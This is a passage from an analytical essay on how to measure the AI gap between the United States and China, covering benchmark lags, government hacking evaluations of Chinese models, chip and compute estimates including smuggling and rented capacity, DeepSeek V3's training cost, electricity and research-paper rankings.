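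Like DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had uneven results when CAISI tested it in late 2025. It scored 93% on one of the same mathematics contests, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges on which GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

### A gap of 2.7 percent

In April 2026, shortly before CAISI published its eight-month estimate, the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and put the American lead at 2.7%. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess. In March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the top rating, 1,503, and the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points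 is 2.7% of 1,464.

The American model's 39-point lead is small but meaningful. On the usual chess scale, its expected share of the votes when people compare the two models is 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%.

The percentage is not meaningful, because the scale's zero is arbitrary and only the differences between ratings predict votes. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two models would have 503 and 464, and the American lead would become 8.4%. If it added 1,000, the lead would fall to 1.6%. In both cases, voters would still prefer the American model 56 times in a hundred. Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68° and 50°.

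A percentage like this makes almost any gap look small. In May 2023, GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, then the best open-weight model, by 174 points, which Stanford HAI gives as 15.2%. A 174-point lead corresponds to winning about 73% of the votes.

Comparing the 2.7% with other numbers makes the mistake worse. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences between scores on ordinary benchmarks, a different unit, so the comparison cannot show how much the gap has shrunk. In Stanford's own Arena figures, the lead was five points, or 0.4%, in February 2025, so by this measure it grew over the following year. China Daily called 3 percent the lowest gap on record in October 2026, but Stanford's Arena figures include smaller ones.

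Arena and CAISI also measure different things. Points on CAISI's scale convert to the odds of solving a task, and points on Arena's to the odds of winning a vote. If two models both answer a question correctly, voters will choose by style, and for a hard question they may not know which answer is right. Stanford HAI itself cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that developers can privately test variants of a model on Arena, and that training on Arena-style data raises a model's standing there. A close result on Arena is decent evidence that ordinary users will like both models, but little evidence of which country could automate a laboratory first.

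### Backward and forward

The research institute Epoch AI combines benchmarks much as CAISI does. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also estimates a slope for each benchmark, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. In data covering models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is close to that average, even though the tests were different.

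Both figures describe a *backward-looking gap*, which is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on a later version of Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level with 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. This estimate is imprecise because Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, though some of that uncertainty probably moves all the models' scores up or down together.

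A *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability, while a *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level. The two are equal if both countries improve at the same steady rate. If the leader has just made a big jump, the forward-looking gap grows but the backward-looking gap stays the same. Analysts can estimate the backward-looking gap from published scores, but they always have to forecast the forward-looking one.

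The difference mattered in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model up to then. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was based largely on Arena, where Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building web pages and finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

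In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag on two indexes. These were the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on which only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat Kimi K3, and the ECI, for which scaling01 calculated a preliminary Kimi K3 score of 155.5. Models come out weeks or months apart, so an earlier American model seldom has exactly the same score. Scaling01 therefore compared Kimi K3 with the American models scoring just below and just above it, and separately compared the two countries' trend lines.

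| Index | Lag behind the neighbouring American models | Lag between trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The indexes disagree mainly because they give weight to different skills. Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand, and 58% of the total goes to agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and short coding problems. Kimi K3 was strong at these tasks. It was much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards the ECI, and still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model there. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the better measure of general capability. That seems right, so a company choosing a coding assistant and a government worried about scientific breakthroughs could reasonably use different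 indexes.

Kimi K3 compared even more favorably on the tests Moonshot chose. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. None of the benchmarks tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and 24 tested vision or agents.

Kimi K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark whose tasks are entirely private, so its good results can't be put down to having seen the tests. AA-Briefcase tests office work, such as building spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model came second with a rating of 1,543, behind Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. Moonshot's previous model had only 816. V4 Pro's poor results on held-out benchmarks therefore don't generalize to all Chinese models.

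The ECI figure of 4.4 to 5.3 months is also too precise. It is based on a score of exactly 155.5, but scaling01 gives a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. By Epoch's scores, American models passed the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more and guessed six, partly because Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at maximum effort, which usually meant the model wrote far more than its American rivals. He also pointed out that Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score was right on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

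Headlines about a vanished lead also tend to come when the gap looks smallest. As thezvi notes, China appears to fall another day behind each day it does not release a model, and then to catch up all at once when it does. A fair comparison needs either trend lines or several launches from each side.

scaling01 measured the forward-looking gap against Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched on 7 April 2026 and had an estimated ECI score of 161, well above Kimi K3's. Extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, and it reported the gap as 11 months, counted from Mythos Preview's launch. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement, the remaining time was a little under eight months, or a little over five on Moonshot's own steeper trend. These forecasts assume that past rates of improvement will continue, which is a strong assumption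 because those rates keep changing.

Months are an awkward unit for measuring a lead because, when progress speeds up, the difference in capability grows even if the lag stays the same. thezvi thinks the recent fall in the lag may not reflect any real narrowing in what the models can do.

### Hacking tests

The British and American governments test hacking ability on its own, with tests that are closer to a real use of AI than exam questions are. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking until then, scored 24%. *China's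 Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test was a *cyber range*, a simulated company network that the model has to break into step by step. This one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable American models did so six and seven times.

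Kimi K3 was therefore far behind at hacking, even though it ranked third in the world on a general index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one possible reason. However, the American models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the public could not have got the same results from them, and UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

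The two institutes did not convert these results into months, but AISI had just done so for earlier models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as American models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. The lag was longer on the cyber range, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than an American model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

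AISI's figure measures the gap between open-weight and closed models, which only partly overlaps with the gap between China and the United States. It is also backward-looking, because the comparison models all dated from February 2026 or earlier. Two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had since made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would match them.

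By the end of the year, one Chinese model had at least come close. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its parameters in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with an Anthropic model from June on three new and better-protected ranges. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. With so few attempts, these differences are no reason to think the Chinese model is better, but the results support AISI's conclusion that the two are comparable. Measured from June to October, the Chinese model was about four months behind, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly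 held".

If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was, a Chinese model reached Mythos Preview's level by October, earlier than scaling01's trend lines had implied for general capability. The frontier had advanced by then, though. Neither model could break into AISI's hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten, although AISI had mistakenly given the OpenAI models some extra starting access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the December 2026 frontier sometime in 2027, which implies a lag of between one month and a year.

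Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. A speaker could therefore cite one real result to show that China had passed an OpenAI flagship, and another to show that the same OpenAI model broke into a network the Chinese model had failed to break into. None of AISI's ranges has human defenders, so results on them don't show that a model could break into a well-guarded network.

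### What tests of released models leave out

Public comparisons cover only the models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and Anthropic restricted who could use it even after that. Fable 5, which scaling01 puts at about the same level on the ECI, did not come out until June. Counting from Anthropic's first internal access could add up to three and a half months to the American lead, but perhaps less, since the February version may have been weaker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says that an earlier version was only about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and that nearly saturated tests then hid how much better the April version was.

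Chinese labs have unreleased models too, and Kimi K3 must have existed for some time before Moonshot announced it. Unreleased models therefore change the gap only to the extent that one country's labs wait longer than the other's to release them. scaling01 thinks American labs wait longer, because they do more safety testing and because the legal position on releasing models with dangerous skills was uncertain. That is plausible, but outsiders have no good measurements of the delay in either country, so claims that the true gap is much larger than the published one, or that China is secretly level, rest partly on guesswork.

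The scores also leave out the cost of running the models. Chinese models have a reputation for being cheap, and AISI's estimates for V4 Pro support it. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost an estimated $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for the American model it had matched. The difference was much smaller when CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

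Kimi K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase and took nearly an hour per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Axios wrote that it cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, but that presumably compares prices for a given amount of text, and Kimi K3 generates a great deal of text while it works. A model that matches a rival's score only by working much longer is worse in practice. It is more useful to compare what each model can do for the same money or in the same time, but most headline rankings don't do this.

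Benchmarks compare single copies of models, but a country's economic or military benefit comes from all the copies it can run at once. scaling01 argues that in an all-out contest, it would matter a great deal whether a country had a million of the newest chips or only older ones, because chips limit both the number of copies and their speed. Parrack estimates the American advantage in compute at nine to one. With that advantage, a country could run nine times as many copies as a rival whose model was equally good and needed the same compute per copy, even though the two models would get the same benchmark scores.

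## Chips, computing power and electricity

A company needs chips and electricity before it can train a model, so forecasters count them to guess which country will lead next. Their reasoning is based on the scaling laws. If more training compute reliably gives better models, the country with the most compute should pull ahead.

This works only if the chips perform as specified, no other input runs out first, and the chips are used by frontier labs rather than, say, a video app choosing what to show next. The follower must also be unable to make up for missing chips with better methods or by copying. This last condition is doubtful. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the American chip controls of 2022, Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less compute, such as compressing models.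 This is a correlation, and the shift might have happened anyway, but it is what one would expect from labs short of chips.

Chips differ so much in speed that analysts usually count them in *H100-equivalents*, named after a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. A chip that calculates half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, which can matter as much as raw speed.

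### Two rankings of national compute

*中国算力发展指数白皮书(2023 年)* (2023), a white paper on computing power, is the source of the estimate that puts China ahead, with 39% of the world's AI computing power against 31% for the United States. It was published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. CAICT multiplied the number of AI servers shipped in each of the previous six years by the average performance of a server that year, then added up the results. The total was 178.5 exaFLOPS for China and 451 for the world (an exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second).

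Those totals are for 2022. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has since grown 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 2022 compute would be about 3% of the total after three years, so the 39% figure is very little evidence about the present. People still quote it as current. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, cite it as evidence of China's "notable advantages" without mentioning the year.

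CAICT's earlier editions also show China's lead shrinking. According to The Hindu, the 2021 edition put China's share at 52% and the United States' at 19%. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) put them at 45% and 28%. The lead fell from 33 points to 17 and then to 8.

The method also counts many weak machines. China's 178.5 exaFLOPS came from about 820,000 servers, an average of about 220 trillion calculations per second each. A single H100 chip can do about 500 trillion on numbers of the same length (32 bits), and a server for training large models usually holds eight of them. Most of the servers CAICT counted were of little use for building a frontier model, even in 2022.

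Epoch AI compiled a list of large AI chip clusters. As of May 2025, it put about three-quarters of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. The list probably misses more computing power in China than in the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, warns that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. But to match the listed US total, China would need unlisted clusters with about four times the combined performance of its listed ones.

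A third method uses customs records and domestic chip production, so it doesn't depend on finding data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes one such estimate, in which 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | 2022 | AI servers shipped over six years | 39% | 31% |
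| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | Known large clusters, by location | 15% | About 75% |
| Epoch AI, customs | 2022 to 2026 | AI chips, by location | About 10% | 72% |

China's official statistics are now closer to the American estimates than to CAICT's old one, but they should be read with caution. The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) puts the country's AI compute at 90 exaFLOPS at the end of 2024 and 788 in June 2025. That increase is too large to have been installed in six months, and 90 is half of what CAICT had reported for 2022, so these figures cannot all measure the same thing.

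The later official figures are at least consistent with each other. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the 788 exaFLOPS in 16-bit calculations. An H100 does about a quadrillion of those per second, so China had roughly 790,000 H100-equivalents. GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026) reports an official total of 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025. If that is also 16-bit, it comes to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The Chinese government's own report ranks China second.

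Claims of a comfortable American lead can rest on equally poor counts. The United States has more than 5,000 data centres, over ten times as many as any other country, but a data centre may hold anything from a few racks of office servers to half a million AI chips. Epoch AI's list includes planned sites, such as a five-gigawatt Meta campus that Epoch marks as rumoured and unlikely. The Federal Reserve left Chinese sites out of its chart of planned clusters because too little is known about them. Adding up announced projects will therefore overstate the American lead.

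A country's share of compute, even when measured correctly, can overstate how far its models lag. If the American stock is 7.2 times the Chinese one, and stocks grow 3.3-fold a year, China has as much compute as the United States had about 20 months earlier. Most estimates put Chinese models only four to eight months behind. Better methods and distillation may explain part of the difference, as may the division of American chips among more labs and many more paying customers. China also uses chips that the customs estimate counts elsewhere or omits.

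### Huawei's output

China's largest maker of AI chips is Huawei. Epoch AI cites reports that it made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China. Five to one exaggerates the difference, because Nvidia was selling China the H20, a chip that it had slowed down to comply with American rules. By the conversion rates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 910B is worth about a third of an H100 and an H20 only about 15%. If all million were H20s, Nvidia supplied a little over twice as much compute as Huawei. (The H20 has unusually good memory, though, which makes it better at running finished models than its rating suggests.)

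Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Huawei 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C made since early 2024, which together have the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s. Adding chips from Alibaba, Baidu and smaller Chinese makers brings the total to 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Most of the uncertainty is about how much computing power each chip provides. The performance figures come from Huawei's specifications, and ChinaTalk calls it an open question how well the chips and their software perform in practice.

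Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. That drop would not necessarily mean Huawei was producing less, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. The 2028 figure assumes that export controls hold and that Chinese memory makers can't make up the shortfall, so it deserves less weight than the 2026 one. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

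### Smuggled chips

Every total for smuggled chips is an estimate modeled from a few known cases, because no complete record exists. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the compute in the country, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips had been smuggled into China. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Nearly nine-tenths of these come from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, though in the indictment they explicitly say only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia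 chips than Nvidia later found in its data centres. Epoch AI reduced these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may have gone elsewhere, then raised the result to account for undetected smuggling.

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend largely on the share of smuggling that is assumed to be discovered. Epoch AI's best guess is a quarter, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If 100,000 chips are known to have been smuggled, the total would be 1 million at a discovery rate of 10% and 125,000 at 80%.

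The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. A computer drew values from these ranges many times, and the median total was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 to that figure, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on the CNAS count. A single piece of news can also change these estimates a lot. The Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

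Official records give firmer evidence of smaller amounts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. These purchases prove that some chips got through, but can't be used to estimate the total. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has maintained that there is no evidence of diversion, but Quartz reports that a senior Commerce Department official contradicted him, and the Supermicro indictment makes his position very hard to defend.

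### Rented chips

A Chinese lab does not need to smuggle a chip that it can rent. It can pay for time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or elsewhere and use them over the internet, which American rules long generally allowed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about a million H100-equivalents this way, more than from any other source:

| Source of China's compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
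|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million chips, close to the official Chinese figure. Including rented chips, China had access to about 2.8 million, or 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold. A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how many chips it would take to train and run China's models, and also got about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but both methods have errors large enough that it could be partly luck.

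The rented part could be much bigger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies own about 16 million and do not publish how much of that Chinese customers use. At the upper bound, which is not a likely value, China would be using nearly half of the world's AI compute. Anyone who infers a safe American lead from the location of the chips, or from Epoch AI's finding that five American companies own 71% of them, is assuming that the amount China rents is near the lower bound.

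The delay in sending data over long distances hardly matters for large training runs, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre and an engineer in Beijing would wait only a fraction of a second. ChinaTalk cites this delay as a reason to doubt that Chinese labs can use rented chips for such runs. One of its readers also argued that the delay hardly matters, and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

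The United States now restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to these companies, according to a summary the law firm Morrison Foerster published that month. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented computing power entirely.

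If that is right, rented chips matter a lot to at least one leading Chinese lab. Releasing a model every year instead of every six months would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six. That would add about three months to its typical lag, which would not necessarily double it. Any loss of quality from having less compute would add to the lag. The report describes a complete loss of access, and nobody yet knows how well the rule will work.

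### What DeepSeek V3 cost

The best-known argument that chips matter less than Americans think is a price. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the American frontier, and reported that training it had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that makes

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

This $5.6 million is the cost of one successful training run, but commentators compared it with the far larger budgets of American labs. In testimony to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen pointed out that it leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments, from which DeepSeek learned how to do the run. It also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 chips. At $30,000 each, about what the universities in the C4ADS records paid, they would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the cost of the training run.

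Some people suspected that DeepSeek had also understated the hours. A rule of thumb can test this. Training takes about six calculations for each parameter and each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model reads: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. So the run needed about

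6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

The reported chip time is 2.788 million hours, or about 10¹⁰ seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 330 trillion calculations per second. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It has slower links between chips but about the same calculating speed, with a limit of roughly a quadrillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers. The chips would have been running at a third of that limit, which is ordinary for a large training run. DeepSeek did much of the work on 8-bit numbers, for which the limit is twice as high, so the reported time is more than enough for the training.

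The claimed hours are therefore plausible. Putting all 671 billion parameters in the formula would imply that each chip ran at six times its 16-bit limit, but V3 uses only a fraction of them at a time, which is a large part of why it was cheap. The check is limited because outsiders can confirm the number of parameters from the published model but have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens, the chips would have needed to run at about two-thirds of the 16-bit limit, which is possible with 8-bit numbers but would be remarkable.

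Allen sees some merit in the view that DeepSeek's V3 showed American export controls failing, but rejects the conclusion that developers don't need huge numbers of advanced chips. V3 is poor evidence for both claims. It was trained on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so it mainly shows what a good lab could do with American chips bought before the rules were tightened. The final training run was also small compared with China's total computing power. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk later counted in China could in principle supply the run's 2.788 million chip-hours in about an hour and a half. A shortage of chips still limits how many experiments a country's labs can try, how large their next models are, and how many people can use them at once.

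### The "electron gap"

In October 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of an "electron gap", writing that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. The American grid has around 1,300 gigawatts of capacity, and China's additions that year equalled about a third of that. Arbel and Tokson mistakenly write that the additions exceeded the entire American grid. Cheap energy was also one of Huang's reasons for predicting that China would win.

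The eight-to-one ratio reflects a real difference in building speed but overstates the difference in useful power. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce only a fraction of their rated output. The new plants also serve the whole country, including its factories and electric cars, and China does not have the chips to use much of that electricity for AI.

AI's share of electricity demand is still modest. Epoch AI lists an expansion of Colossus 2 as needing about 1.6 gigawatts for 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would draw about 19 gigawatts. The actual figure would be somewhat higher because older chips are less efficient. China's share, a tenth of the total, would need two or three gigawatts. That is well under 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2024, so a lack of electricity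 is not holding Chinese AI back. Plentiful power helps China use less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

The warning makes more sense as a forecast about the United States. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that rate, the United States keeps 72% of it, and chips become no more efficient, American data centres would need about 20 more gigawatts in 2026 and about 50 more in 2027, as much as the whole country added in 2024. New chips use less power for the same work, which would delay the problem, but growth at this rate would still cause it within a few years.

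The main dispute is whether American companies can get around limits on electricity supply. Arbel and Tokson, who expect electricity to hold back even self-improving AI, think China may have the advantage in power. Others argue that AI companies can outbid almost everyone else for it. A planned Oracle cluster on Epoch AI's list would hold $6.6 billion of hardware and draw 262 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, its electricity would cost about $184 million a year. The hardware would cost $1.3 billion a year if spread over five years, so paying double for electricity would raise the combined bill by only about an eighth. Companies can also avoid waiting for the grid. Meta's site in Louisiana, for example, is to have three new gas-fired plants with a combined capacity of 2.26 gigawatts.

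Delay is a more serious threat than price, because turbines, transformers and permits take time to obtain even when money is available. Elon Musk predicted in May 2025 that AI could run short of power by the middle of 2026. As of October 2026, Epoch AI still found new AI computing capacity doubling every nine months. This is evidence against an early shortage, but it is not decisive, because the measure counts all chips sold, including any that lack the electricity to run.

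## Counting papers, patents and researchers

Chips and electricity limit what a country's labs can build in the next year or two. Counts of research papers are meant to predict further ahead, on the theory that the country with the best science today will have the best products later. In *How Leadership & Research Is Driving China's Tech Ascent*, Sahai (2026) cites a ranking by the journal Nature that gives China 59,472 papers and the United States 37,995, and calls this a lead of 36%. China's lead is actually 57%, because 36% is how far the American total falls below the Chinese one. But a raw count gives a paper that nobody reads the same weight as the one that introduced the transformer.

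### How the Critical Technology Tracker works

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that the Australian government set up in 2001, tries to count only important papers. Its Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries in 74 fields, from machine learning to submarine propulsion. In the report that launched it, *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues (2023) warned that "Western democracies are losing the global technological competition".

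For each field, ASPI's staff write search terms and run them in Web of Science, a database of papers and their citations (references from other papers). They have to remove false matches, because a term like "microsatellite" can mean either a small spacecraft or a repeating stretch of DNA. They keep the most-cited 10% of each year's papers, which they call high-impact. According to ASPI's *Methodology*, they then divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors, and each author's share among that author's institutions. On a paper with five authors, an author with two institutions earns 10% of the credit for each. ASPI counts the country with the most credit over five years as the leader in that field.

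China led 69 of the 74 fields in 2021–2025, up from 66 in 2020–2024, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026). One of the three it gained was natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The United States had led that field only narrowly, with 24.8% of high-impact papers to China's 24.1% in ASPI's figures for 2019–2023, so a small shift could change the leader. A lead that narrow adds as much to the count of fields led as China's 72.9% share in hypersonic detection. Each field also counts once regardless of size, though ASPI found 103,150 high-impact papers on machine learning from 2003 to 2023 and only 434 on AI algorithms and hardware accelerators.

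ASPI also gives each field a "technology monopoly risk". The risk is high if the leading country has at least three times as many high-impact papers as the runner-up and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. The thresholds for medium risk are twice as many papers and five institutions. In 2019–2023 China had nine of the top ten institutions in machine learning but only 2.4 times as many high-impact papers as the United States, so the risk was medium. The risk is now high in machine learning and 40 other fields.

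"Monopoly" is a misleading word for a lead in research papers. China met the test for high monopoly risk in drones for 2019–2023 with 38.4% of the high-impact papers, so other countries produced more than 60%. Even a country that produces most of the papers on a subject can't prevent others from reading them.

### The case for counting papers

Research comes before products, so a count of papers may show a country's strength before it has any products to test. Highly cited research seems to feed into inventions. Gaida and colleagues cite evidence that patents refer to 80% of the papers in the top 0.01% by citations, 60% of those in the top 0.1% and 40% of those in the top 1%, but to almost none in the bottom half.

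Gaida and colleagues also argue that the tracker would have made a Chinese hypersonic missile test in 2021 less surprising, because China published 48% of the high-impact papers on advanced aircraft engines, a field that includes hypersonics. But the figure covers 2018 to 2022, so it includes more than a year of papers published after the test, and one success doesn't show how often a lead in research comes to nothing. Jet engines, which belong to the same field, may be an example of such a failure. Gaida and colleagues mention reports that Chinese jet engines were unreliable, and building reliable ones takes skills that people can't learn from papers.

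The other attraction of counting papers is that they are public, so anyone can repeat the count, though this is only partly true of the tracker. ASPI keeps its search terms secret so that nobody can game the ranking, the same trade-off that CAISI made with its private benchmark. In 2025 ASPI began selling access by subscription, according to its *Funding & Team* (2026). ASPI's *Research* lists three fields that anyone can view free, none of them in AI. Outsiders can still write their own searches, and other counts also show China publishing a great deal of highly cited research.

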